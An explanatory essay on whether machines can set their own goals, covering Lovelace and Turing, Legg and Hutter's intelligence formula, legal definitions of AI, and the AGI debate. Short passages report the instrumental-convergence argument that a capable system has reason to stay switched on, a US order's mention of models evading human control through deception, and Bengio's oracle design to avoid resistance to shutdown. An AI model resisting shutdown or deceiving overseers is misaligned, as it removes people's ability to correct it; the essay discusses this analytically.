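# The claim that a machine cannot set its own goals, and how it relates to the definition of AI

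## What the claim says and what "its own goals" can mean

The claim that a machine cannot set its own goals is one of the older positions in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). People who hold it usually accept that machines pursue goals, sometimes better than any person could, and deny only that a machine could come up with one. *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026), a management column in The Philippine Star, gives a typical argument. Machines optimise, optimising needs a target, and "the machine doesn't select the target; someone else does". A navigation program finds the quickest route to a destination it didn't choose, and a chess engine didn't choose to play chess. The claim also matters to the definition of AI, since some definitions of intelligence include choosing goals and others don't.

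Whether the claim is true depends largely on what "its own" and "cannot" mean, and people use each in several ways. An experiment at the AI company Anthropic, described in Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), illustrates this. In it, 16 copies of the company's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's prompt told each copy what to build, and asked it to break the problem into pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. Nobody assigned tasks after that. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file, and in most cases it took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. After two weeks the copies had produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini gave one copy the vaguer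 job of criticising the design and restructuring the code to improve its overall quality.

That job is close to the instruction "improve this program". Suppose the agent decided that one file had grown too long and split it in two. Somebody had told it to improve the program, but not to split the file. Two sensible people could agree on everything that happened in the computer and still disagree about whether the agent had set itself a goal.

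### Programs, rewards, models and agents

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper behind much of this debate, Alan Turing (1950) described programming a machine to do something as putting into it the instruction table that makes it do that thing. He also described using a reward signal, which makes a machine more likely to repeat whatever it did just before the signal arrived. He added that this definition does not assume the machine feels anything. Engineers now mostly train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They supply examples or rewards, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its output improves.

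A language model is trained on text to predict what comes next. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Maud van Lier and Gorka Muñoz-Gil (2024) describe a model that, given the words "A cat is", assigns a 90% chance to "an animal" and 10% to "cute". The text the model starts from is called the prompt. Further training on people's ratings pushes the model towards answers that people find useful.

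Engineers call a language model an agent when software runs it in a loop. In the loop described in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the model proposes a command or a change to a file, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the work is done. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) says that a coding agent decides what information to obtain, what changes to make and how to assess their effects, but does not list the objective among these decisions. Philosophers require more of an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil explain that, for philosophers, an agent is something that things can be *up to*, as it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch.

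An assigned goal is one that a person gives to a system through an instruction, a program or a reward signal; Carlini's compiler is an example. A subgoal is one that a system adopts only because it helps to reach another goal, as when a copy of Claude set out to repair one failing test. A final goal is one pursued for its own sake, as a person may want a friend's company and nothing further from it. A goal can be both assigned and final, because "assigned" describes where it came from and "final" describes what it is for. Winning is both for a chess program, which aims at nothing beyond it, even if its makers wanted the win for publicity.

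Vague instructions make these distinctions harder to draw. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* calls an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated, and "improve this program" leaves nearly all of that unstated. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, told an agent to improve an AI model's quality and speed and left it running overnight. It ran 37 experiments and achieved a 19% gain. The agent chose the experiments, but Lütke had named speed as a goal, and speed can be measured directly. An agent told to raise "code quality" must also decide, at least in part, what counts as quality. That is more than finding a means to a fixed end, and it is the best reason to think that the agent in Carlini's experiment did some goal-setting, although it was filling in the details of a goal that someone else had supplied.

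### Four senses of a self-set goal

In the weakest sense, a goal is a system's own if the system chose it. Carlini's agents meet this standard, since they claimed tasks that no person had picked out. A chess program meets it only for subgoals. It can choose to go after a queen rather than a pawn, but it cannot choose any goal above winning. Toby Walsh made this point in *Dark intentions* (2018) about AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which only ever maximises its estimate of the chance of winning the current game. A person also chooses whether to play. Machines do choose subgoals, so defenders of the claim must mean that machines cannot choose higher-level goals. How high an agent's choices reach is a matter of degree. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes agents that act on request, agents that start on a schedule, and agents that judge from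 the situation when something deserves attention. Even agents of the last kind are watching because somebody set them to do so.

Other people mean goals that nobody gave the system. The chess program fails this test. The coding agent fails it for the compiler as a whole, but its smaller goals are harder to classify. Nobody named them, yet they fall under Carlini's instruction, and the model's taste in code presumably came from its training. People do not obviously pass either, since parents, schools and evolution helped shape what they want. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system starts from goals set by a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature", but they require the individual to go on to form *new* goals out of its own history. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack open food with a stone may then start trying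 to crack open anything it comes across. They call this kind of autonomy authentic, and their account does not rule it out for machines.

A goal can also be a system's own because it serves the system's survival. Hunger does this in humans, and it is rooted in autopoiesis, a living thing's continuous production of its own parts. A chess program, by contrast, is not harmed by losing a game. Carlini watched one of the coding agents accidentally type a command that shut down the loop it was running in. The episode proves little, since people have fatal accidents too, but it is hard to say what the agent lost.

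Here it matters whether survival is a final goal or a subgoal. Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), sets out the argument that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to stay powered on, since it can't finish anything once someone switches it off. A machine that guarded its power supply for that reason would have survival as a subgoal, and would lose the reason when the task ended. An animal wants to live even when it has no task to finish. But plenty of human goals do nothing for survival, and a hunger striker's goal works against it. Someone who ties ownership of goals to survival therefore has to say that a person's goals grow out of being alive, which is a weaker link than saying that they help the person survive.

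In the most demanding sense, a system has its own goal only if it can examine that goal and revise it. The Philippine Star's columnist contrasts David Hume, for whom desire sets the goal and reason works out how to reach it, with Immanuel Kant, who held that reason can also judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. The chess program cannot examine or revise its goal. Carlini's agents constantly revised their subgoals, and when stuck they often kept a record of failed approaches, but they could not cancel the compiler project. If one had written that the project was a waste of money, the loop would have started a new session with the same prompt. That limit comes from a few lines of Carlini's script, so it leaves open what the model could do in another arrangement.

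People pass this test if Kant was right. If Hume was right, a person who gives up an aim does so because another desire outweighs it, and people differ less from machines. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call the Kantian ability self-governance. They think it requires some form of consciousness, so they leave it out of their own test for agents.

### Four strengths of "cannot"

The claim that a machine "cannot" set its own goals may be about today's systems. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, and suggest which existing designs might be combined to build one. Such findings quickly go out of date. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports an internal test that compared Claude's choice of the next step in a research project with a human researcher's, at difficult points in real work. Claude scored 51% in November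 2025 and 64% the following April. This is evidence about choosing subgoals, not final goals, but a statement about what "AI" could choose would have needed rewriting within half a year.

A somewhat stronger "cannot" applies to every system of one design, including ones nobody has built yet. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades arguing that computers could not match human judgement. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in an older edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, argues that he had found a real weakness in programs that reason from explicit logical rules, but that this is only one way of programming a computer.

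A still stronger claim covers any computer running any program. *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?* (2025), an opinion piece in the Otago Daily Times, states that "No 'self' can ever arise from software code." Its examples include a system that reads number plates at a car park and a banking application that will never decide to invest a customer's money in Bitcoin for its own benefit. Both examples are accurate, but each describes one system, while the conclusion is about all software that anyone will ever write.

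The strongest version of the claim covers any artificial thing, whether or not it is a computer. Turing saw how hard it is to draw that boundary. An engineer might one day grow a complete human being from a single skin cell, and nobody would want to call that building a thinking machine. Yet the person would be artificial in some sense, and would presumably have their own goals in the same sense that the rest of us do. Anyone making the strongest claim needs a reason to exclude that person, and the reason will probably be about life or bodies rather than artificiality.

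Proving a broader version of the claim would also prove the narrower ones, but evidence for a narrower version doesn't establish a broader one. A proof about every artificial thing would settle the matter for computers, and so for this year's models. A thousand failures by this year's models leave the question about computers open, because the next program may differ in just the respect that matters. Turing made this point when he asked whether there are "imaginable" computers that would succeed, rather than whether the computers of his time would. He also argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other machine that moves through distinct states. A single success by any such machine could therefore refute the claim about all computers, since every sufficiently large computer could do the same with the right program. This argument concerns only behaviour, so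 someone who thinks that owning a goal takes more than behaving as if one owned it can reject the inference.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answers

The modern claim goes back to a note that Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To head off exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do, Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. She was writing about mathematics rather than goals, and meant that the engine could follow an analysis but could not anticipate new truths. Her argument extends easily to goals, though, because a machine that cannot originate anything cannot originate goals.

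Turing treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to thinking machines. One of his replies was that the evidence she had gave her no reason to think a machine could originate anything, but it didn't show that none could. If some digital computer could, Babbage's engine might have been able to mimic it, given enough storage and speed. Turing also asked who can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The same doubt applies to whether people's goals are their own.

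One variant of the claim is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines did so all the time, and that people who think otherwise wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order. In a footnote, he pointed out that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only".

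"Have initiative" appears elsewhere in the paper, in a list of things that people say no machine will ever do. The list also includes being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. Turing marked several items with the page where he discusses them, but he did not do so for initiative.

Turing gave one explanation for the whole list of claims. He thought people seldom support them, and instead generalize from the thousands of machines they have seen, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He attributed many of the limits to the small storage of the machines people had met. This explanation fits the car-park example rather well, but it addresses why people believe the claim, and a belief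 that rests on a poor sample can still be true. Turing also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

Turing had considered initiative earlier, in a 1948 report. Teresa Numerico's *The New Machine* shows that the report centres on a choice between a perfectly disciplined machine and one that has some initiative but risks making mistakes. The report describes machines with deliberately incomplete instructions. When nothing determines such a machine's next action, it picks one at random. A pleasure signal from the trainer then makes the choice permanent, and a pain signal cancels it. Numerico notes that the judgement is made outside the machine.

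The 1950 paper keeps to this pattern but loosens it a little. Turing imagined a child-machine that does its homework because the teacher tells it to and because it accepts whatever the teacher says as true. It would also follow other imperatives, such as dropping a method once a quicker one is known. Turing thought the machine might produce some of these itself, but they are subgoals. The paper answers a critic who holds that machines cannot choose anything, but a critic who holds that somebody always gives a machine its goal could accept every reply in it and point to the teacher. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", but did not say what the other criterion might be or who would supply it.

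## Where goals appear in definitions of AI

Nearly all definitions of AI mention goals, but only some say that a person has to supply them. That requirement changes what it means to claim that a machine cannot set its own goals.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of the field, called AI the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and thought that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. This definition covers achieving goals but not choosing them. McCarthy described planning programs as starting with facts about the world and a statement of a goal, then working out a strategy, which suggests he expected programs to be given their goals. But his definition does not require this, so a machine that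 chose its own goals and achieved them would also count as intelligent.

McCarthy acknowledged that nobody had a solid definition of intelligence that didn't rely on comparison to humans, because nobody could yet describe in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent.

### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence meant to apply to any machine. They condensed informal definitions from psychologists and other experts into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives signals and sends back actions, including a person pressing buttons, which is a much weaker requirement than philosophers attach to the word.

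Legg and Hutter then had to decide how the agent would learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining it in words would assume too much about the agent's grasp of language, since explanations don't work very well even on dogs. They chose a separate signal, the reward, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what it must do to get the reward varies. They compared this to training an animal, which in a narrow sense only wants treats, though the trainer can make the treats depend on any trick.

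The formula gives an agent, written $\pi$, a single score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they think that preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent. They point out that someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a polynomial that continues with 58 fits the same four numbers.

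As a toy example of how the score works, suppose that only two environments exist. One is a game described by Legg and Hutter with two moves, up and down. The agent gets a reward whenever its move differs from its previous one, and the rewards halve each round so that the total stays within 1. The other is chess, with a reward of 1 for a win. If the shortest program for the alternating game takes 2 bits and the shortest for chess takes 10 (real programs would be far longer), the weights are 1/4 and 1/1024.

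A chess program that always wins at chess but earns nothing in the alternating game scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that keeps a table of its recent moves and the rewards that followed plays chess badly, but it learns to alternate by trial and error and earns, say, 0.6. Its score is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, about 150 times higher. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learner because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

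If the rule of the alternating game is then reversed to reward repeating the last move, the learner starts repeating and ends up with roughly the same score as before. Another agent that had adopted alternating as its own goal and ignored the reward would achieve that goal under both rules, but it would get nearly all the available reward under the original rule and none under the reversed one. The reward always comes from the environment, so an agent's success at a goal it set for itself raises its score only if the environment happens to reward it. Even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score, does not choose what it maximises.

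A goal in this framework need not be assigned by a person. Legg and Hutter specified only the roles of agent and environment and left open how either works inside, so the reward might come from an experimenter, the weather, or a sensor inside a robot's casing that tracks its battery. Many people would consider a goal that comes from such a sensor the robot's own, much as they consider hunger their own.

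*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper that proposes a different way to compare agents, raises two of the usual criticisms of the formula. The score depends on which computer one uses to measure program length, and it depends almost entirely on environments whose shortest programs take 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need more. Legg and Hutter had argued that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, and few for any reasonable machine. But even a few bits can change the ranking, since in the toy case 8 more bits for the alternating game would put the chess program ahead. Both criticisms concern the weights, and changing the weights would not alter where the reward comes from.

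### Who defines the objectives in law

Until recently, the legal definitions referred to goals set by people. In May 2019 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI. These defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

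The US Congress wrote the phrase "human-defined objectives" into a law enacted on 1 January 2021, and it remains in the chapter of the U.S. Code on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). The European Commission used it in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, a 2021 working paper for the negotiations between member states, reproduces the proposed wording, which covers software that uses certain listed techniques and can generate outputs for human-defined objectives. Later that year the Council of the EU (2021), where the member states' governments negotiate, reworded the definition so that an AI system had to be able to determine *how* to achieve objectives that humans had defined. The Council said it wanted to make the definition clearer, and it also wanted to keep ordinary software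 out of the law.

Not every definition used the phrase even then. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces an older American definition that covers, among other things, any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". Humans set goals, so that description does not exclude a machine that does the same.

On 8 November 2023 the OECD's members removed the words "human-defined" from their definition of an AI system. In the revised text, an AI system works "for explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* lists clarifying the objectives as one purpose of the revision. The OECD also published a longer explanation, with a disclaimer that it expressed its authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. According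 to this explanation, there is a scientific consensus that objectives can be explicit, as when a developer programs them directly, or implicit, as when people specify a set of rules or when the system "is capable of learning new objectives".

The explanation gives two examples of implicit objectives. Developers program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules, which serve the objective of protecting lives. The car does not "know" this objective, which belongs to the people who wrote the rules. Nobody explicitly programmed ChatGPT's objectives. It acquired them partly by imitating text that humans wrote and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Those objectives are in the system in some sense, but people supplied all the material from which it learned them. The OECD's revision therefore removes a phrase that had settled whether machines can set their own goals, but it does not endorse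 the idea that they do.

European legislators followed the OECD. Article 3(1) of the final AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" without specifying who defines them. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are goals that can be deduced from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, which need not involve a person.

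The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its purpose is to help one department with its work. European law therefore assigns a human aim to the use of every AI product, but leaves open where the goals inside the system came from.

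ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022, corrected December 2025) still uses the older phrase, defining an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A 2025 draft amendment by ISO/IEC bases its definition of generative AI on this one. Under the standard, ChatGPT would therefore work for human-defined objectives, although the OECD's explanation used ChatGPT to illustrate objectives that nobody had explicitly programmed.

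The standard's definitions are also hard to reconcile with each other. It defines an AI *agent* as an automated entity that acts "to achieve its goals", without specifying who sets them. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, quotes the standard's definition of an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention. The entry notes that this contradicts several other definitions, including one from the US standards agency NIST in which human operators assign the goals. If an AI system must serve human-defined objectives and an autonomous one can change its own goal, the definitions leave unclear whether an autonomous AI system is impossible by definition or is a system that starts with human objectives and may abandon them.

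### What follows for the claim

Suppose a machine counts as AI only if people defined the objectives it works towards. Then no AI works towards a goal that nobody gave it, and the claim is true, at least in that sense of a self-set goal. But it is true by definition, just as it is true that no bachelor is married. If engineers built a machine that came up with its own goals, it would still work, but people would have to call it something other than AI. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether such a machine is possible.

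The American and ISO definitions describe systems that produce outputs for human-defined objectives, but they do not say that the systems pursue only those objectives. A machine could serve the objectives it was given, pick up others along the way, and still fit the text. So even as a matter of definition, the claim that a machine cannot set its own goals does not follow. Turing pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence also lacks the word "only". American officials did not treat the phrase as a guarantee of obedience either. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor has since revoked, borrowed the statutory definition, and its list of definitions also covers models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

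McCarthy's definition, the OECD's revised one and the EU's don't specify who sets the goals. Legg and Hutter's belongs in the same group because, although the reward is external, it places no restrictions on what an agent can be. The agent that always alternates still counts as an agent, though it scores poorly. Under any of these definitions, "no AI can set its own goals" is a claim about what machines can do, which has to be settled by evidence.

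The evidence needed to show that a system's goal is "its own" depends on what the phrase means. If it means that the system chose the goal, a record of its decisions might be enough. If it means that nobody gave the system the goal, someone would have to trace the goal back through the training data, which is much harder. The definition doesn't favour the view that a system has set its own goal in either sense. The Commission's idea of an implicit objective is easy to satisfy, since an observer can deduce an objective from the behaviour of a spam filter.

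General AI raises a more interesting possibility. The argument runs:

1. A general AI can do, or learn to do, any intellectual task that a person can.
2. Setting one's own goals is an intellectual task that people can do.
3. No machine can set its own goals or learn to.
4. Therefore no machine can be a general AI.

The reasoning is valid. Anyone who accepts the first two statements must either give up the claim that machines can't set goals or conclude that general AI is impossible. People often predict machines that will match humans at everything and add, as a reassurance, that such machines will never have aims of their own. Given the first two statements, that position is a contradiction. The claim about goals is also much harder to defend than it first appeared, because it now requires an impossibility result, a proof that no system of a given kind could do the task under given conditions.

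The second statement is the weak point, because it isn't obvious that setting a goal is a task. A task comes with a standard for doing it well or badly. In Legg and Hutter's framework that standard is the reward, and without it there is nothing to score. They allowed that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. On this view, an agent needs a goal before it can have a task.

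Many everyday choices of goals can be judged against a standard. A supervisor who asks a student to find a research question worth three years of work can judge whether the student found a good one. Anthropic could compare Claude's choice of the next research step with a researcher's only because somebody could tell better steps from worse ones. In these cases the standard is a higher goal, such as advancing the field, and the student or Claude is choosing a subgoal. If the supervisor instead asked the student to decide what to care about for its own sake, it is hard to see how anybody could judge the answer without already caring about something.

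People still criticise each other's final goals. We think that someone who devotes their life to revenge has chosen badly, and not just because revenge rarely benefits them. Setting final goals is a difficult task if Kant was right that reason provides a standard for judging them, and not a task at all if Hume was right that it doesn't. The argument that general AI is impossible without self-set goals therefore depends on an old, unresolved dispute about people, which testing machines will not resolve.

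The problem is worse for some senses of a self-set goal than for others. Choosing a goal and examining or revising one are things a system does, and it could do them well or badly. But a goal might also count as self-set because nobody gave it to the system, or because it serves the system's survival. These are facts about the goal's history and effects, not skills the system could learn. The second statement is therefore false for these two senses, since a machine could learn every intellectual task that people can do without ever having a goal of its own in either sense.

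If there is a standard for setting goals well, the second statement holds, but the claim about machines becomes harder to defend. Engineers train systems by rewarding them for meeting a standard, so anyone who denies that a machine could learn to set goals has to explain how this differs from other tasks. If there is no such standard, the claim could be true and general AI could still exist, as a machine that could do anything people can do, as well as they can, once somebody told it what to aim for. McCarthy described the ultimate aim of AI research as programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans, and this machine would meet that description.

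## Whether general intelligence requires setting one's own goals

Several researchers would not call a machine generally intelligent if it never has to work out what is worth doing. Others would readily call it generally intelligent, and some think people ought to build such machines.

### Finding the problem as well as the answer

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, has argued for years that general intelligence has to find its own problems. In his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, he credits AI's successes to designers who simplified problems until existing computers could handle them. VentureBeat's *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* quotes his conclusion that truly general computers "will need the capability to define and structure their own problems".

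Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) set a similar condition in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, writing that a truly general AI would have to "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention". *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists their sentence in the same table as Legg and Hutter's definition, which has no such condition. Roli and colleagues also doubt that any algorithm could meet it, because of differences between algorithms and living things. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, attributes the difference to the fact that organisms manufacture themselves.

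Roitblat's own reasons, given in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), concern the kinds of problem that people face. Roitblat borrows the idea of a well-structured problem from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Chess is well structured because it has a starting position, a fixed set of moves and a clear test for having won. Climate change isn't, because somebody has to decide whether to take carbon out of the air, put less of it in, or build barriers around places like Venice, and even afterwards nobody can say for certain whether the solution worked. Roitblat says that when engineers apply AI to a problem like this, a person first turns it into a well-structured one.

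He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the prompt and the selection of problems to solve. He lists only one contribution by the machine, adjusting the parameters. He says that crediting the machine for the result is like crediting someone for running a marathon when they drove to within a few feet of the finish.

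One of Roitblat's examples is a medical study that compared a language model working alone with physicians, some of whom could consult a model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians who used a model wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the prompt writers made the difference. Perhaps they did, but a prompt is only text, and the example doesn't show that a person has to write it.

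The count of 17 to 1 is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A similar list for a human physician would credit evolution with the design of the brain, and teachers with the curriculum and the exams. Entries can also move from the human side to the machine's. Part of "selection of problems" does, since Tobias Lütke's overnight agent chose its own experiments.

Roitblat's better argument is that finding the problem is often the hard part. Anyone who passed high-school algebra can solve E = mc², he says, but Einstein had to see mass and energy in a new way to write it down. If he is right, a system that only solves problems people have already formulated doesn't do some of the most difficult thinking that humans do, so it is odd to say that it covers the full range of human abilities.

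His other main example is a puzzle. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each covering two squares, will cover it exactly. If two opposite corners, both red, are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A person could not realistically try every arrangement, since even the full board allows over 12 million. But every domino covers one red square and one black, and the damaged board has 30 red squares and 32 black, so 31 dominoes cannot cover it. The same reasoning works for a board of any size. Roitblat held that the models of early 2025 could repeat insights like this from the web but could not reach one for a problem that nobody had solved. This claim has not held up, as AI systems have since proved long-standing open conjectures in mathematics.

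The person who has the insight about colours did not choose the puzzle, though. Rethinking a problem and choosing one are different abilities, and a machine could be excellent at the first while people supplied every question. Roitblat's climate example falls somewhere between them. Choosing to build flood barriers instead of cutting emissions is a large decision, but it serves a goal the person started with, which is to limit the damage from climate change, so it is a very high-level subgoal. Even fairly narrow machines need subgoals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a driverless car has no time to consult a human controller before it avoids an accident. Roitblat makes a good case that a general intelligence must be able to choose subgoals at every level, up to questions like what to do about the climate, but his examples do not show that it also needs final goals of its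 own.

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) try to show something close to the claim that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals. They start from Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and observe that an environment doesn't itself supply rewards. Its states are better or worse only relative to a goal, so the goal has to be in place before intelligence can be measured. They argue that an intelligence tied to goals fixed in advance can hardly be fully general.

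Weinbaum and Veitas think it would be absurd to repair this by giving the agent a universal goal that contains all the others, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of those goals would work against the rest. For example, a gardener can't keep the grass short and also let it grow into a meadow. Settling on a goal gives an agent a point of view from which to act, and they think doing so takes a kind of intelligence that the usual definition overlooks. On their account, general intelligence starts with "the formation or identification of the problems to be solved".

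Somebody has to choose between a lawn and a meadow before a gardener can start work, but it doesn't have to be the gardener. A gardener who can create either, depending on what the owner wants, is more versatile than one who can only mow, and still has only one goal at a time.

Weinbaum and Veitas make a stronger case about development. Babies learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear, and a theory that begins with a finished agent and a finished goal can't explain how either came about. But this objection applies to theories of how intelligence arises. A system might need its own goals while it is learning and be able to do without them later.

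### An oracle that only answers

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best-known statement of the other side. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, answered yes. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they looked for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They concluded that the best language models already had both.

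They conceded that today's models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do", and that even coding agents typically act only after a user has started a task. But they held that "intelligence does not require autonomy". Their example was the Oracle of Delphi, which they treated as a system that answers accurately but speaks only when consulted. Johnson reports their view that growing autonomy does not make AI systems more intelligent, though it does make responsible design more urgent.

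Chen and colleagues replied, in effect, that autonomy isn't part of intelligence. Will Conner, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, said he would ask a student who had written this passage for much more argument. He thought it quite plausible that anything generally intelligent must be able to form new goals in response to new situations. He objected that autonomy might be necessary for general intelligence without being part of it. A person needs oxygen to think, for example, although breathing isn't a kind of thinking.

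A single real example of intelligence without autonomy would be enough to refute Conner's claim that intelligence requires autonomy, but the oracle is imaginary. The historical oracle spoke through a priestess, who presumably had goals, and Chen and colleagues had to remove them by stipulation. Most people would probably call the stipulated oracle intelligent, which is good evidence of how they use the word but isn't evidence that anyone could build such an oracle.

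Daniel Story raised a different problem at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. Story was writing about bodies, but the same problem arises with goals. If forming goals is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, the definition seems to include it. However, the definition requires only "almost" all of those tasks, so goal formation might be among the few that a general intelligence may lack. The definition doesn't specify which tasks those are.

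Tim Maudlin objected to the whole method, arguing that a big enough table listing a reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly blames the Nature argument on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is how it works rather than what it is made of. Even if Maudlin is right about the table, his argument doesn't show that it falls short because it lacks autonomy. Someone could attach a timer that makes it type out a question unprompted every morning, and it would be no more intelligent. One can therefore accept Maudlin's argument and still agree with Chen and colleagues about goals.

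Two letters in Nature also replied to the comment. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus sent one, and published a longer version in Marcus's newsletter. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they complain that current models "lack persistent goals" and depend on people to formulate tasks and to check and correct the results. They count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for general intelligence and say that Chen and colleagues have quietly lowered those standards.

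However, pursuing goals autonomously could mean choosing them or only working towards them without supervision. Carlini's compiler-writing agents worked unsupervised for days on a goal that somebody else chose. The formal definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as the classic one is Legg and Hutter's, in which the goal always comes from outside the agent. Their complaint about persistence concerns an ability, and their appeal to history doesn't support the idea that the goals must also be the system's own.

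In the other letter, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) does not discuss goals, but his argument would apply to them. He says that the known mechanism of a language model, predicting the next piece of text, already explains its behaviour, so there is no reason to add intelligence to the explanation. Showing otherwise would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain. By that standard, no machine could ever show that it had set itself a goal, because engineers could always explain its behaviour by its mechanism. The same reasoning would also count against human intelligence if neuroscientists one day worked out how the brain produces behaviour.

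A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. The candidates include a company's model, one version of that model and one conversation with it, and the commenter thinks the distinctions between them come from marketing. This matters more for goals than for intelligence. People can judge an answer without knowing exactly what produced it, but to say that a machine set its own goal, they have to know what set it. When one of the 16 copies of Claude picked a task, for example, it isn't obvious whether the copy, the model or the whole arrangement picked it.

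In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building something close to the oracle. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions, and both would estimate their own uncertainty. It would explain the world without acting in it. They proposed this design for safety, since a system that isn't trying to achieve anything has no reason to resist being corrected or switched off. They thought it could still speed up scientific research and serve as a check on AI systems that do act.

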